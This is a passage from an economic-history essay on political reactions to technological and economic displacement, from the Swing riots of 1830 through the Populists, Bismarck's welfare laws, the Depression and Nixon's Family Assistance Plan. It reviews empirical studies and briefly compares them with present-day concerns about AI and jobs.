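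The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Many MPs spent the winter in London and knew of the Swing riots mainly from newspapers and letters, while voters in market towns could see the ricks burning. One study also counts riots within 10 km, while the other uses county totals, which are much cruder and could miss a local effect. The riots therefore seem to have helped the bill mainly through the election. In the Commons, organised and peaceful pressure had at least as much influence as fear. An earlier paper by Aidt and Franck, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, suggests that fear of revolution may have won over some reluctant Whigs but did not reduce Tory opposition.

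### Who gained

The Reform Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In the towns it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and in the counties to tenants who paid at least £50 in rent. Industrial cities gained MPs at the expense of decayed boroughs, and landowners benefited from the additional county seats. Farm labourers met neither test, and most could not vote until 1884.

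The rioters had more success on the farms where they worked. Some farmers agreed to raise wages, and some landlords and clergymen reduced rents and tithes, but many farmers later broke their promises. The riots may also have slowed the spread of machines. The discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, first issued in 2017 and later revised, reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted. Caprettini and Voth left this finding out of the article they published in 2020, so the finding is weak evidence that the labourers won a lasting delay.

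Poor relief then became harsher. Under the old Poor Law, parishes supported unemployed people and often topped up low wages, and the landowners and tenants who paid the local rates increasingly complained about the cost. A royal commission on the system and the riots attributed 300 of 410 cases of rioting to low wages and unemployment. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 nevertheless aimed to stop relief for able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately unpleasant. In 1845 it emerged that workhouse inmates at Andover, in one of the counties where rioting had been heaviest, were so hungry that they ate the marrow and gristle from old bones they had to crush for fertiliser.

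Labourers who tried to organise peacefully did no better. In 1834 six men from Tolpuddle in Dorset were sentenced to transportation after they had formed a society to resist wage cuts. Unions had been legal for a decade, but the court convicted the men of swearing a secret oath, under a law of 1797. The government pardoned them two years later.

Voth drew a more generous lesson from the riots than Parliament did. He told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important it is to have welfare systems that protect the people who lose them. This is a reasonable inference, since unrest was milder where labourers had other income, but his article with Caprettini does not test it directly because they lacked sufficient data on poor relief. The riots also broke out even though England had a relief system in 1830.

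An unreformed Parliament might well have passed something similar to the new Poor Law, since Whigs and Tories had agreed before 1832 that the old system needed changing. But the Reform Act did little to make Parliament more responsive to the labourers. Many of the new voters paid the rates that funded poor relief, while the people who depended on it still couldn't vote.

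## Railways, electricity and political protest, 1870 to 1914

Most American farmers of the late nineteenth century could vote, unlike the English labourers who wrecked threshing machines in 1830. When railways helped to push down crop prices, many of these farmers joined the new People's Party, whose supporters called themselves Populists. The party was a national force for only a few years, but several of its demands later became law.

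### How railways lowered crop prices

Suppose a farmer near a city grows wheat for 70 cents a bushel and delivers it for 5, and so breaks even at 75 cents. A farmer on the distant plains grows it for 50 cents but pays 40 to ship it, and so needs 90. If a new railway cuts that freight to 15 cents, wheat from the plains can sell in the city for 65 cents, and the nearby farmer loses money on every bushel sold at that price. The plains farmer gains until railways and steamships connect more land in the American West, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Russia, and the price drops for everyone.

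Technology reduced the farmers' earnings by bringing in competitors, much as imports do. This was displacement only in a loose sense, because no machine had taken over their work. Most of them carried on working for less, as the handloom weavers had.

Lower prices were more dangerous for farmers in debt. Cotton sold for 11 cents a pound in 1881 and 4.6 cents in 1894, according to W. W. Norton's *What were the origins and the significance of Populism?* A farmer who owed $110 could have paid it off by selling 1,000 pounds of cotton in 1881 but would have had to sell almost 2,400 pounds in 1894, not counting interest.

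Economic historians disagree about how badly off farmers were. Douglass North argued that real farm prices barely changed, because the goods farmers bought also became cheaper, and that railway freight rates were stable or falling. Others emphasise the uncertainty farmers faced. *Populism and Its Discontents, 1882-1906* (2025) estimates what farmers lost by misjudging future prices, and finds that these errors peaked in both wheat and cotton states at the height of the Populist movement in the 1890s. North's argument also applies less well to farmers in debt, because their mortgages did not shrink as prices fell.

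### From the Farmers' Alliances to the People's Party

Farmers first tried to help themselves by joining the Farmers' Alliances, which in the 1880s ran lecture circuits and set up cooperatives so that members could trade without going through merchants. They also wanted government to control what railways charged. But in 1886 the Supreme Court stopped the states from regulating traffic that crossed their borders, and the federal Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 was only partly effective. Alliance leaders helped launch the People's Party in 1891, and it adopted its platform in Omaha, Nebraska, in July 1892.

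The Populists' best-known demand was for the government to coin silver freely as well as gold, at a ratio of 16 ounces of silver to one of gold. The dollar was tied to gold, and prices had been falling for years. Coining silver would put more money into circulation, raise crop prices and make debts easier to repay. Populists also wanted public ownership of the railways and a graduated income tax, a tax that many hoped would replace tariffs that made manufactured goods expensive. They proposed a "subtreasury" system of federal warehouses, where farmers could store crops at harvest and borrow cheaply against them.

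The People's Party was strongest in the Mountain West, on the Plains and in parts of the South, and weak in the industrial Northeast. In 1896 it endorsed William Jennings Bryan, a Democrat who supported free silver. Bryan did poorly in manufacturing areas and lost, and by 1900 the party had little support left.

### Railways and the Populist vote

Anelli, Morelli and Pappalettera (2026), in *Railroads and the Silver Shoes of Populism*, examine whether railway competition produced these votes. For each county, they measure how much competition from all other counties increased between 1870 and 1890 because railways made transport cheaper. In the 1894 congressional elections, the People's Party did nearly 3 percentage points better in counties where this increase was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between counties).

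The effect was concentrated in counties that depended on few crops. Farmers in a county with many crops could lose money on wheat and still sell potatoes, but in a specialised county nearly everyone lost at once. This probably also made it easier for people to see the loss as a shared political problem.

Han and Milner (2026), in *The First Wave of Globalization and Electoral Populism in the United States*, put more weight on world trade. They measure how easily each county could reach the country's seaports, counting a port for more if it handled more foreign trade and for less if it cost more to reach:

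Port access = the sum, over all ports, of trade volume × (1 + freight per ton ÷ 38.7)^−3.05

Here 38.7 is the average value of a ton of goods in dollars, and the exponent measures how sharply trade falls as costs rise. If the freight charge to a port falls from $8 to $4 a ton, the weight on that port's trade rises from 0.56 to 0.74.

Han and Milner tracked counties through the elections of 1870 to 1900. In presidential elections, a one-standard-deviation increase in port access was associated with a populist vote share 2.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average share of 8 percent. With their full set of controls, the figure is about 1.8 points. The prices of the crops a county grew also fell more steeply where port access was better. The political effect of access was larger in counties that had specialised in cotton, barley or wheat in 1870, before the steepest price falls.

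Earlier research that they cite seems to contradict this, since it found more Populist votes in 1892 where New York and Chicago were expensive to reach. Both results could be right, because much of Kansas and Nebraska was still remote in 1892 but had gained more access than almost anywhere else since 1870.

The effects measured in the two 2026 studies are hard to separate. The same railways exposed a county to both American and foreign rivals, and the big ports were also the biggest American cities, so Han and Milner cannot be sure that their measure isolates foreign trade. They also acknowledge that railway routes were not random, and do not claim to have proved cause and effect. The fall in prices under the gold standard affected every county, so neither comparison can measure its full influence. Railways very probably added to the Populist vote, but by only 2 or 3 points, so money, debt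 and local organisation could also have contributed substantially.

### The meaning of "populist"

Han and Milner count a party as populist if it set a pure people against a corrupt elite and claimed that it alone represented the people, and they include the People's Party. De Bromhead and O'Rourke disagree in *Should history change the way we think about populism?* They follow the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, whose definition also requires a claim to sole representation but puts more weight on treating some citizens as not really part of the people. In their view, the People's Party attacked elites but never claimed to be the people's only true representative. In an interview published by CEPR (2023), a network of economists, O'Rourke said the Populists were more like Bernie Sanders than Donald Trump.

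The party's record on race makes it harder to defend. The Farmers' Alliance excluded black members, and southern Populist politicians supported segregation laws. Some Populists attacked bankers in antisemitic language. De Bromhead and O'Rourke reply that such prejudice was common in the other parties, and that black and white Populists cooperated in some places. They also argue that the Populists were right that gold was driving prices down, which leading economists of the day denied.

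The definition does not change the voting results, but it limits what the results imply about Han and Milner's comparison with modern populist voting. Farmers hurt by a new technology turned to a party that wanted secret ballots and directly elected senators. Economic loss helped produce a protest vote, and the parties and leaders available in the 1890s influenced whether that vote threatened democracy.

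### How long the demands took to become law

Congress passed an income tax in 1894, only two years after the Omaha convention, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1895. Most of the convention's other successful demands took much longer to enact.

| Demand in 1892 | Outcome | Years after 1892 |
|---|---|---|
| Postal savings banks | Law of 1910 | 18 |
| Graduated income tax | Constitutional amendment and new tax, 1913 | 21 |
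| Direct election of senators | Constitutional amendment, 1913 | 21 |
| Federal crop warehouses and loans | Partly met by the Warehouse Act of 1916 | 24 |
| Cheap farm credit | Farm Loan Banks, 1916; Intermediate Credit Banks, 1923 | 24 and 31 |
| Public ownership of railways | Not adopted, though regulators could cap rates from 1906 | – |
| Free coinage of silver | Not adopted | – |

The Warehouse Act was a weaker version of the subtreasury. The government licensed warehouses, and farmers could use the receipts as security for a loan, but they still had to find a lender. A farmer who was 40 at the time of the Omaha convention was 61 when the income tax began and 64 when the Farm Loan Banks did. Farmers who had lost their land in the 1890s gained little from either.

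These dates are a problem for Anelli and colleagues' explanation of the Populist Party's disappearance, which relies on what they call commitment politics. In their account, voters ordinarily let politicians use their discretion, but people who expect to lose in the market stop trusting that discretion and prefer candidates who commit to specific measures. They argue that the major parties in the 1890s still had the money and institutions to win back trust, so they could credibly adopt Populist demands, and the movement dissolved. They suggest that modern populism has lasted longer because those conditions no longer hold.

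But the party had collapsed by 1900, well before most of the laws passed. Its voters may have believed the Democrats' promises, as the theory implies, but there are other explanations. New gold discoveries increased the money supply after 1896 and crop prices recovered, which gave farmers much of what they had wanted from silver. In the South, Democrats used violence and new voting restrictions against the coalition. De Bromhead and O'Rourke mention Grimes County, Texas, where a terrorist campaign destroyed an alliance of black and white Populists. Urban reformers who had never been Populists also supported the later reforms. The party put these ideas on the national agenda, but it is hard to say how many would have failed without it.

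### Strikes along the Swedish power lines

Farmers could protest by voting, and industrial workers could also strike. Swedish records show which workers went on strike after electricity arrived. The share of the country's parishes connected to an electricity grid rose from less than 5 percent in 1906 to more than 40 percent in 1916.

*More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) compares strikes in 2,470 parishes. It concentrates on 192 that got electricity because they lay between two large hydroelectric plants, Olidan and Älvkarleby, which the state wanted to link. The state had chosen the plants' sites mainly for their waterfalls and their place in a national network, so the parishes' early access to power was not the result of already booming industries or already restless workers. Before the parishes were connected, strikes there had followed the same trend as elsewhere.

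After a parish was connected, strikes rose by about 11 percent. This figure understates the change because it is based on the logarithm of one plus the number of strikes, and most parishes had none. In a simpler version of the test, connection made a parish about 8 percentage points more likely to have at least one strike in a four-year period.

Most of the additional strikes were for higher pay. Strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose much less. Among more than 5,600 strikes between 1891 and 1920, Molinder and colleagues found only two whose declared aim was to resist mechanisation. Employment in the connected parishes grew by about 11 percent, with more medium-skilled jobs and a smaller share of the population in farming. Electricity also made factories more vulnerable to stoppages, since an owner who had invested in expensive machinery lost more when it stood idle. This gave workers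 more leverage, meaning the harm a group can do by withholding work, taxes, votes or obedience.

Farm labourers in Sweden were the most likely to lose out from electrification. Electric motors could thresh and clean grain, and a small one cost less than an unskilled worker's annual wage. Yet strikes by farm workers did not rise significantly. Much the same threat had driven English labourers to riot in 1830. In Sweden, however, industrial jobs were growing nearby, and the English unrest had also been milder near manufacturing centres.

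So the extra strikes came mainly from workers whom electricity had made more valuable. The evidence is less decisive when Molinder and colleagues split it by sector, because the estimates for pay strikes and defensive strikes overlap. Farm labourers were hard to organise and had no lasting national union until 1918, so the absence of strikes does not prove that they were content. Some may have left for other work or put up with their situation. For the same reasons, a wave of strikes after the spread of AI would not by itself show that AI was displacing the strikers, nor would an absence of strikes among other workers show that their jobs were safe.

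### Social insurance in Bismarck's Germany

Germany introduced health insurance for industrial workers in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. No country had attempted anything on this scale. Nearly all men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, but the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, did not need its confidence to stay in office. Prussia, the dominant state, gave richer men's votes more weight in its own elections. From 1878 the government banned socialist organisations and newspapers, although socialists could still stand for election as individuals.

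Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from the socialists, whose vote had risen from 3.2 percent in 1871 to 9.1 percent in 1877. He later told the Reichstag that even the modest reforms achieved so far existed only because many people feared social democracy. This makes Germany a natural example for theories in which rulers offer transfers to avoid sharing power.

The transfers were limited. Sick pay lasted up to 13 weeks and was worth at least half the local wage, but workers paid two-thirds of the contributions. Employers financed accident insurance, but it paid out only after 13 weeks, so the sickness funds covered most minor injuries. The central government directly subsidized only the pensions. The reforms clearly improved workers' lives, but it is uncertain how much income they moved from rich to poor.

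Bismarck's social insurance laws also failed to weaken the socialists. Around 35 percent of Prussian industrial workers already had health insurance through their firms, crafts or mining guilds, so the health insurance law extended coverage more in some constituencies than in others. In *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, Kersting (2025) compared constituencies over seven elections from 1874 to 1890, controlling for the share of industrial workers in each. The socialist vote grew more where more people were newly insured. A one-standard-deviation difference in new coverage went with an additional rise equal to about 80 percent of the party's average gain between the elections before and after the reform.

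Benefits began only in December 1884, after that year's election, so voters were at first responding to the promise of insurance. Socialist deputies had voted against the law as inadequate, but the party campaigned as the real source of social reform, and Kersting thinks voters believed it. Constituencies with little earlier insurance may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer miners, who were already covered. Still, the groups had followed similar trends before the reform, which makes the result fairly persuasive.

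Bismarck may have had more success in the long run. Kersting finds signs that the Social Democratic Party became more willing to work through parliament. By 1914 tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008).

Displacement explains little of this. *Problem Pressure and Social Policy Innovation*, by the political scientists Horn and Kevins, attributes the laws largely to the speed of industrial growth. Mining and other dangerous industries were expanding, and an injured worker had to prove that the employer was liable. Older local insurance funds were growing but could not always pay out in a crisis, and workers who moved to another district could lose their cover. Some funds also paid for strikes, which gave the government a further reason to intervene.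 Employers preferred insurance to stricter safety rules.

Rivalry with the socialists affected when the laws were introduced and how they were promoted, but industrial growth created the problems that nearly all parties agreed needed solving. Machines mattered mainly because they drew people into risky work in unfamiliar places. The design of the laws reflects this, since a worker who lost his job to a machine could claim nothing under any of them unless he was also ill, injured, disabled or old.

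## Mass unemployment and its politics between the world wars

People lost their jobs in the 1930s mainly because spending collapsed, banks failed and governments that had tied their currencies to gold allowed prices to fall, not because machines replaced them. Many people blamed machines anyway. In the winter of 1932–33 American newspapers were full of the Technocrats, a group of engineers who argued that machines had outgrown an economy based on prices and wages. But American unemployment almost vanished when war orders revived demand in the early 1940s, even though the machines were still in use. The Depression is therefore a poor test of how people react to technology, but a better one of how they react when millions lose their work at once, and of the common belief that the jobless revolt.

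### An Austrian village without work

Marienthal, about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, grew up around a textile factory that shut down in 1929. Two years later, a team of researchers from Vienna studied how the closure had affected residents. In *Marienthal*, first published in 1933, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported that only one family in five still had a member in regular work. Three-quarters of families depended on unemployment relief, and incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

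According to *The Marienthal Study*, from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, the fieldwork ran from November 1931 to May 1932. The team kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories, and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day. Forty families listed their meals for a week. Every researcher also had to do something useful in the village, so the team handed out clothes, taught dressmaking and ran a free clinic, taking notes while they worked. Late in the study, they hid and timed people walking down the main street. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often, since the women still had households to run.

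Before the closure Marienthal had been a stronghold of the Social Democrats, with a busy workers' library and many clubs. The village records show how much of this activity declined:

| Activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Social Democratic Party membership | 1927–31 | −33% |
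| German nationalist athletic club membership | 1927–31 | −52% |
| German nationalist glee club membership | 1927–31 | −62% |
| Workers' cycling club membership | 1927–31 | 0% |
| Social Democratic cremation society membership | 1927–31 | +19% |

Cost does not explain why the library, newspaper and clubs lost readers and members. The library had stopped charging for loans, the newspaper had a cheap rate for the unemployed, and the clubs had cut their fees to almost nothing. The two groups that kept their members offered financial benefits: bicycle insurance and help with funeral costs. Nearly everyone had free time, but nobody looked after the village park, and it became overgrown.

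The figures probably overstate the apathy a little. Several start in 1927, two years before the factory closed, and some people had since moved away, including the office staff who made up much of the glee club. Jahoda and colleagues write that the main change in library use was a fall in the number of readers. But they also report that the average reader borrowed 3.23 books in 1929 and 1.60 in 1931, which on its own accounts for the whole drop in loans.

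Voting hardly changed between 1929 and 1932. The Social Democrats' share of the village's vote went from 80 to 79 percent, and turnout stayed above 90 percent, though voting was compulsory. Fights after party meetings had once been common, but the worst incident of the 1932 campaign was the destruction of a few posters. People did accuse their neighbours more often. Anonymous letters claiming that someone was working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and nearly all of the increase came from accusations that proved unfounded.

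Marxists of all kinds had expected mass unemployment to bring revolution, as Christian Fleck recalls in his introduction to a later edition of the book. Clavey (2019) argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. Lazarsfeld and Jahoda were socialists and had reason to hope for a more rebellious village, which makes their finding more believable.

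Evidence from one village can't show that the jobless never revolt. Jahoda and colleagues noted that the calm in Marienthal contradicted "everything that is happening in Germany", and suggested that people quarrelled less because they all shared the same fate. They also could not tell whether a new local branch of the Nazi party would change this. The study does show that people can keep their political loyalties while losing the energy to act on them, which an election result would not have revealed.

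### Who voted for Hitler

German unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. Over the same years the Nazi share of votes cast rose from under 3 percent to 37 percent, but most of the unemployed probably voted for other parties.

The ballot was secret, so researchers have to infer who voted for whom from local totals. Suppose a district has 1,000 adults, of whom 400 are self-employed, and the Nazis get 700 votes. Even if all 600 others voted Nazi, at least 100 of the self-employed must have too. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, worked out limits of this kind for 681 districts. They then used a statistical model to estimate the most likely figures within those limits, with districts grouped by religion (Protestant or Catholic) and level of unemployment.

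In July 1932 the Nazis won the votes of 31 percent of eligible Germans. Their support was lower among the unemployed in Protestant areas with high unemployment, who were by far the largest group of jobless voters. The unemployed leaned towards the Communists, and in Protestant areas also towards the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among what King and colleagues call the working poor: shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers, domestic workers and people who helped in a family business. Catholic domestic workers were an exception and mostly stayed loyal to the Catholic Centre Party.

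King and colleagues explain the split by what each group stood to gain. Germany introduced unemployment insurance in 1927 but cut it severely between 1930 and 1932. Unemployed people wanted the benefits restored or increased, and the Communists promised them this. A shopkeeper whose takings had halved was not entitled to unemployment benefit and had property to protect. The Nazis offered him cheap credit, attacked big business and defended private property.

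The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The model implies that about 91 percent of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932. That is a share of everyone eligible, including people who stayed at home, so almost the entire group would have had to turn out and vote for the party. King and colleagues also admit they cannot explain why the self-employed in Catholic areas with high unemployment strongly supported the Social Democrats and the Centre Party.

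Debt was another grievance for many farmers, because falling prices made their loans harder to repay, as in the United States in the 1890s. In *Debt Deflation and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Albers, Kersting and Reiske (2026) estimated each county's exposure to this squeeze from its farm debt before the crisis and what its farmers produced. Where exposure was one standard deviation greater, the rise in the Nazi vote between 1928 and 1932 was a fifth of a standard deviation larger. The Nazis took these votes mainly from agrarian and conservative parties.

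Albers and colleagues also calculate that without the debt squeeze, less extreme parties would have had enough seats to form a majority against the Nazis. This is a bolder claim because it depends on extrapolating from differences between counties to a national total. Even with enough seats, those parties would have had to agree to govern together.

### Austerity and the Nazi vote

Heinrich Brüning, the German chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded to the slump by cutting spending and raising taxes, mostly by emergency decree. Adjusted for prices, central government spending fell by 14 percent between 1930 and 1932, and the German states' spending by 8 percent. Critics called him the "Hunger Chancellor". *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether his spending cuts and tax increases helped the Nazis.

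They followed up to 98 cities through the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933, allowing for local unemployment and house-building, a rough measure of the local economy. Where a city's spending was one standard deviation lower, its Nazi vote share was about 0.4 standard deviations higher. *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2020), a shorter account by the same researchers, expresses their various estimates as two to five percentage points of vote share. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest association with Nazi support.

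A weak local economy could have caused both a city's budget cuts and its Nazi votes. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore used an instrument, the share of each city's 1929 budget that came from central government. Cities that relied heavily on this money had to make deeper cuts when Berlin reduced it, whatever their own politicians wanted. The estimated effect grew to about 0.7 standard deviations, but the margin of error was so wide that the true figure could be close to zero. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders. The Nazis gained more on the side where the state had tightened its budget more, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of austerity.

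Together, these tests make it likely that austerity added to the Nazi vote, but austerity can't explain the party's breakthrough. The Nazis had already won 18 percent of the vote in September 1930, two months after Brüning's first package, when few people could have felt its effects.

It is also unclear which voters switched to the Nazis. Galofré Vilà and colleagues write that most of the shift linked to austerity came from Brüning's own Centre Party. But King and colleagues estimate that in Catholic areas at least 90 percent of those who voted for the Centre Party or the Social Democrats in 1930 did so again in July 1932, and that no more than 4 percent went over to the Nazis. Both teams worked from local totals, so neither could observe individuals changing parties.

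German democracy ended through a decision by a few powerful men as well as through votes. Economic distress made the Nazis the largest party, but they never won a majority in a free election, and their share of the vote had fallen to 33 percent by November 1932, after Brüning's successor had relaxed austerity a little. They entered government when President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933.

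### Protest and social security in the United States

Unemployment in the United States reached about a quarter of the labour force in 1933, yet no extremist party came close to power. From 1930 Communists, and later other radicals, organised jobless people into unemployed councils and leagues. These groups marched on city halls to demand more relief and carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. They often succeeded locally, but their active core was perhaps 100,000 people, equal to less than 1% of the almost 13 million out of work.

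Politicians worried more about two movements with much wider appeal. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana launched his Share Our Wealth campaign in February 1934. He proposed to cap large fortunes and guarantee every family a home and a basic income, and he claimed more than seven million members. A private poll for the Democratic Party in 1935 suggested that he might win about a tenth of the vote if he ran for president as an independent, possibly enough to hurt Franklin Roosevelt in a close race.

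Francis Townsend, an elderly Californian doctor, wanted the government to pay $200 a month to almost everyone over 60 who agreed to retire and spend the money within 30 days. He argued that this would free jobs for the young and revive trade. About ten million people were over 60, so the plan could have cost $24 billion a year, close to half of national income. Economists thought it absurd, but supporters formed thousands of Townsend clubs and sent members of Congress huge numbers of letters and petitions.

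Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935. It created state-run unemployment insurance, federal grants to the states for poor elderly people and for children, and pensions financed by a tax on wages.

There is a good case that planners shaped this law. Reformers had been drafting social insurance schemes for decades, and Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law in 1932. In June 1934, before the Townsend movement had spread far beyond the West, Roosevelt set up the committee that designed the federal programme. The resulting law was cautious. Wage taxes would start in 1937 but regular pensions only in 1942, and the law excluded farm labourers and domestic servants, and with them a large share of black workers. Unemployment insurance covered people who lost jobs in future, not those already out of work. The unemployed councils had backed a far more generous bill that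 would have paid every jobless person, but the House of Representatives rejected it along with Townsend's plan.

Popular pressure probably affected the law's timing and its treatment of the old. Frances Perkins, the labour secretary who chaired the committee, later recalled Roosevelt saying that Congress could not withstand the Townsend movement unless the government offered a solid pension plan of its own. Reformers had had designs ready for years but had not won a federal law. The planners wrote the act, but popular movements made it much easier to pass. This judgement is harder to test than the effect of the Swing riots, because there was only one federal law and no unaffected region to compare.

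The unemployed themselves benefited more from public jobs. In the spring of 1935 Roosevelt created the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which at its peak employed over three million people to build roads, schools and parks. Lazarsfeld later called the WPA "a spectacular social invention" compared with Europe's reliance on cash relief. Jahoda had come to a similar view when she went back to Marienthal in late 1933. She opposed Austria's new authoritarian government, which was pushing the jobless into a labour service, but she thought only work of some kind could counter their resignation.

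The sit-down strikes came too late to influence the Social Security Act. In December 1936 car workers at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, occupied their factories so that the company could not replace them without removing them by force. After six weeks it recognised their union. Because these strikers had jobs, they could impose costs on the company by stopping production, which the unemployed could not do.

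### The telephone operators

One large group of American workers, telephone operators, did lose their jobs to a machine between the wars, with very little political reaction. In the early twentieth century operators connected calls by hand, and this was among the most common jobs for American women. At one time they made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the country's largest company. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s. Between 1920 and 1940 the company replaced operators with machines in over half of the American network.

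The staggered timing that Feigenbaum and Gross relied on also helps separate the effect of the new exchanges from that of the Depression, which affected all cities. To follow individual operators, they had to link census records ten years apart. This is difficult when women change their surnames on marriage, so they developed a method based on family trees compiled by genealogists.

Ten years after the machines arrived, the women who had been working as operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. But young women who entered the labour market afterwards were no less likely to have a job. Growth in clerical work and in lower-skilled services made up for the lost positions, and some of the new jobs were of kinds that had not existed before.

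Feigenbaum and Gross measured employment, not protest, so the reasons for the political calm have to be inferred. AT&T automated one city at a time over decades, so operators across the country never lost their jobs all at once. Most operators were young and many left when they married, so the company could shed some of them by hiring fewer replacements. School-leavers and their parents had little to complain about as long as offices and shops were hiring.

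The operators also lost their leverage. In April 1919 they had shut down telephone service across much of New England and won a pay rise within a week. A second New England strike failed in 1923. Once a city had automatic exchanges, local calls went through whether or not the operators came to work.

AI may be doing almost the reverse. The pattern that Dominski and colleagues found among young workers may mean that AI is closing off first jobs while sparing people already in the occupation. If so, school-leavers and their parents would have more reason to complain than those of the 1920s had.

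## Automation fears and farm mechanisation in the United States, 1945 to 1972

Unemployment in the United States was about 3 percent when the Korean War ended in 1953. It rose in each later recession and fell only part of the way back in each recovery, reaching 5.6 percent by the end of 1960. Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. In the mid-1960s, factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. These figures come from *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Many people blamed the unemployment and job losses on automation, a word that then covered both self-regulating factory machinery and computers.

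Congress responded first with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which paid for retraining. Its sponsors intended it mainly for experienced workers whose skills machines had made obsolete. As the job market improved, many of those workers found jobs without help, and the programme increasingly served young people and the poor.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum arguing that retraining was far from enough. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Bayard Rustin, who had organised the 1963 March on Washington. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

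The memorandum argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Because most people could buy goods only if they had jobs, it argued, those who lost their jobs would buy less and put others out of work, even though machines could produce what everyone needed. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family "an adequate income as a matter of right". For the transition, it proposed public works, up to a million new homes a year and licensing powers to regulate the speed of automation.

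The committee also thought that cybernation undermined the civil rights movement's demand for jobs, because jobs were vanishing even for white workers. It expected no substantial fall in Black unemployment and called promises of work "a cruel and dangerous hoax". According to The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, Robert Theobald, an economist who signed the memorandum, wrote elsewhere that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would stop unemployment from rising.

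The White House replied politely two weeks later, pointing to Johnson's new War on Poverty and to a commission on technological change that he had asked Congress to create. Congress set it up that August, when the economy was already booming. The New York Review of Books later wrote that the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

### Why mass unemployment did not arrive

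By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 4 percent. The commission blamed the earlier rise on weak demand. It reasoned that employers need fewer people when output per hour rises, and more people look for work when the labour force grows, so total output has to grow fast enough to offset both. It expected output per hour to rise by 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by 1.9 percent in the coming years, while working hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. The economy would therefore have to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. It had grown by 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960.

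The commission's figures support this explanation more strongly than its text does. From 1947 to 1953 output grew by 5.2 percent a year and the labour force by about 1 percent, so output per worker rose by roughly 4 percent a year, and unemployment ended the period at 2.9 percent. Unemployment climbed from 1953 to 1960, when output per worker rose by little more than 1 percent a year. Weak demand can hold productivity down, because firms keep staff they are not fully using, but a large wave of automation should have been visible in these figures.

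Tax cuts in 1964 and then spending on the Vietnam War raised demand. The people the memorandum had expected machines to exclude, including Black, young and unskilled workers, gained more than their share of the new jobs. The war makes this an imperfect test of what a peacetime economy would have done, but the outcome is hard to reconcile with Theobald's prediction.

The commission accepted that machines displaced particular people, sometimes very painfully. It recommended that the government fund 500,000 public jobs at a cost of about $2 billion. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the treasury would pay people whose incomes fell below a set level. The main argument was that a rich country could now afford to end poverty, including among people too old or ill to work. Five members, including the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, complained that the report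 lacked urgency.

### The Family Assistance Plan

Automation had almost disappeared from the debate over a guaranteed income by August 1969, when President Richard Nixon proposed one for families with children. His Family Assistance Plan offered $500 a year for each adult and $300 for each child, or $1,600 for a family of four. Working parents could claim it, which the main welfare programme generally did not allow, and families could keep part of the payment when they earned more.

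*The Failure of Welfare Reform* (Heffernan, 1974) describes a White House paper of April 1969 giving reasons for welfare reform. The number of people on welfare was growing by a million a year, benefits differed widely between states, and some states bore far more of the cost than others. Officials also believed that welfare broke up families, discouraged work and drew poor Black people to other regions. The White House paper's reasons did not include job losses from machines or the riots in Los Angeles, Newark, Detroit and other cities between 1965 and 1968, though the riots had probably made politicians more anxious about urban poverty.

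The House of Representatives passed the plan by 243 votes to 155 in April 1970. In the Senate Finance Committee, John Williams, a Republican, showed that it fitted badly with other benefits. A Chicago family that earned $720 a year would have $6,128 after tax, counting the new payment, a state supplement, food stamps, medical care and subsidised housing. A similar family that earned $5,560 would end up with $119 less than that. Liberals complained that the plan's guarantee of $1,600 for a family of four was too low, since 39 states already guaranteed more.

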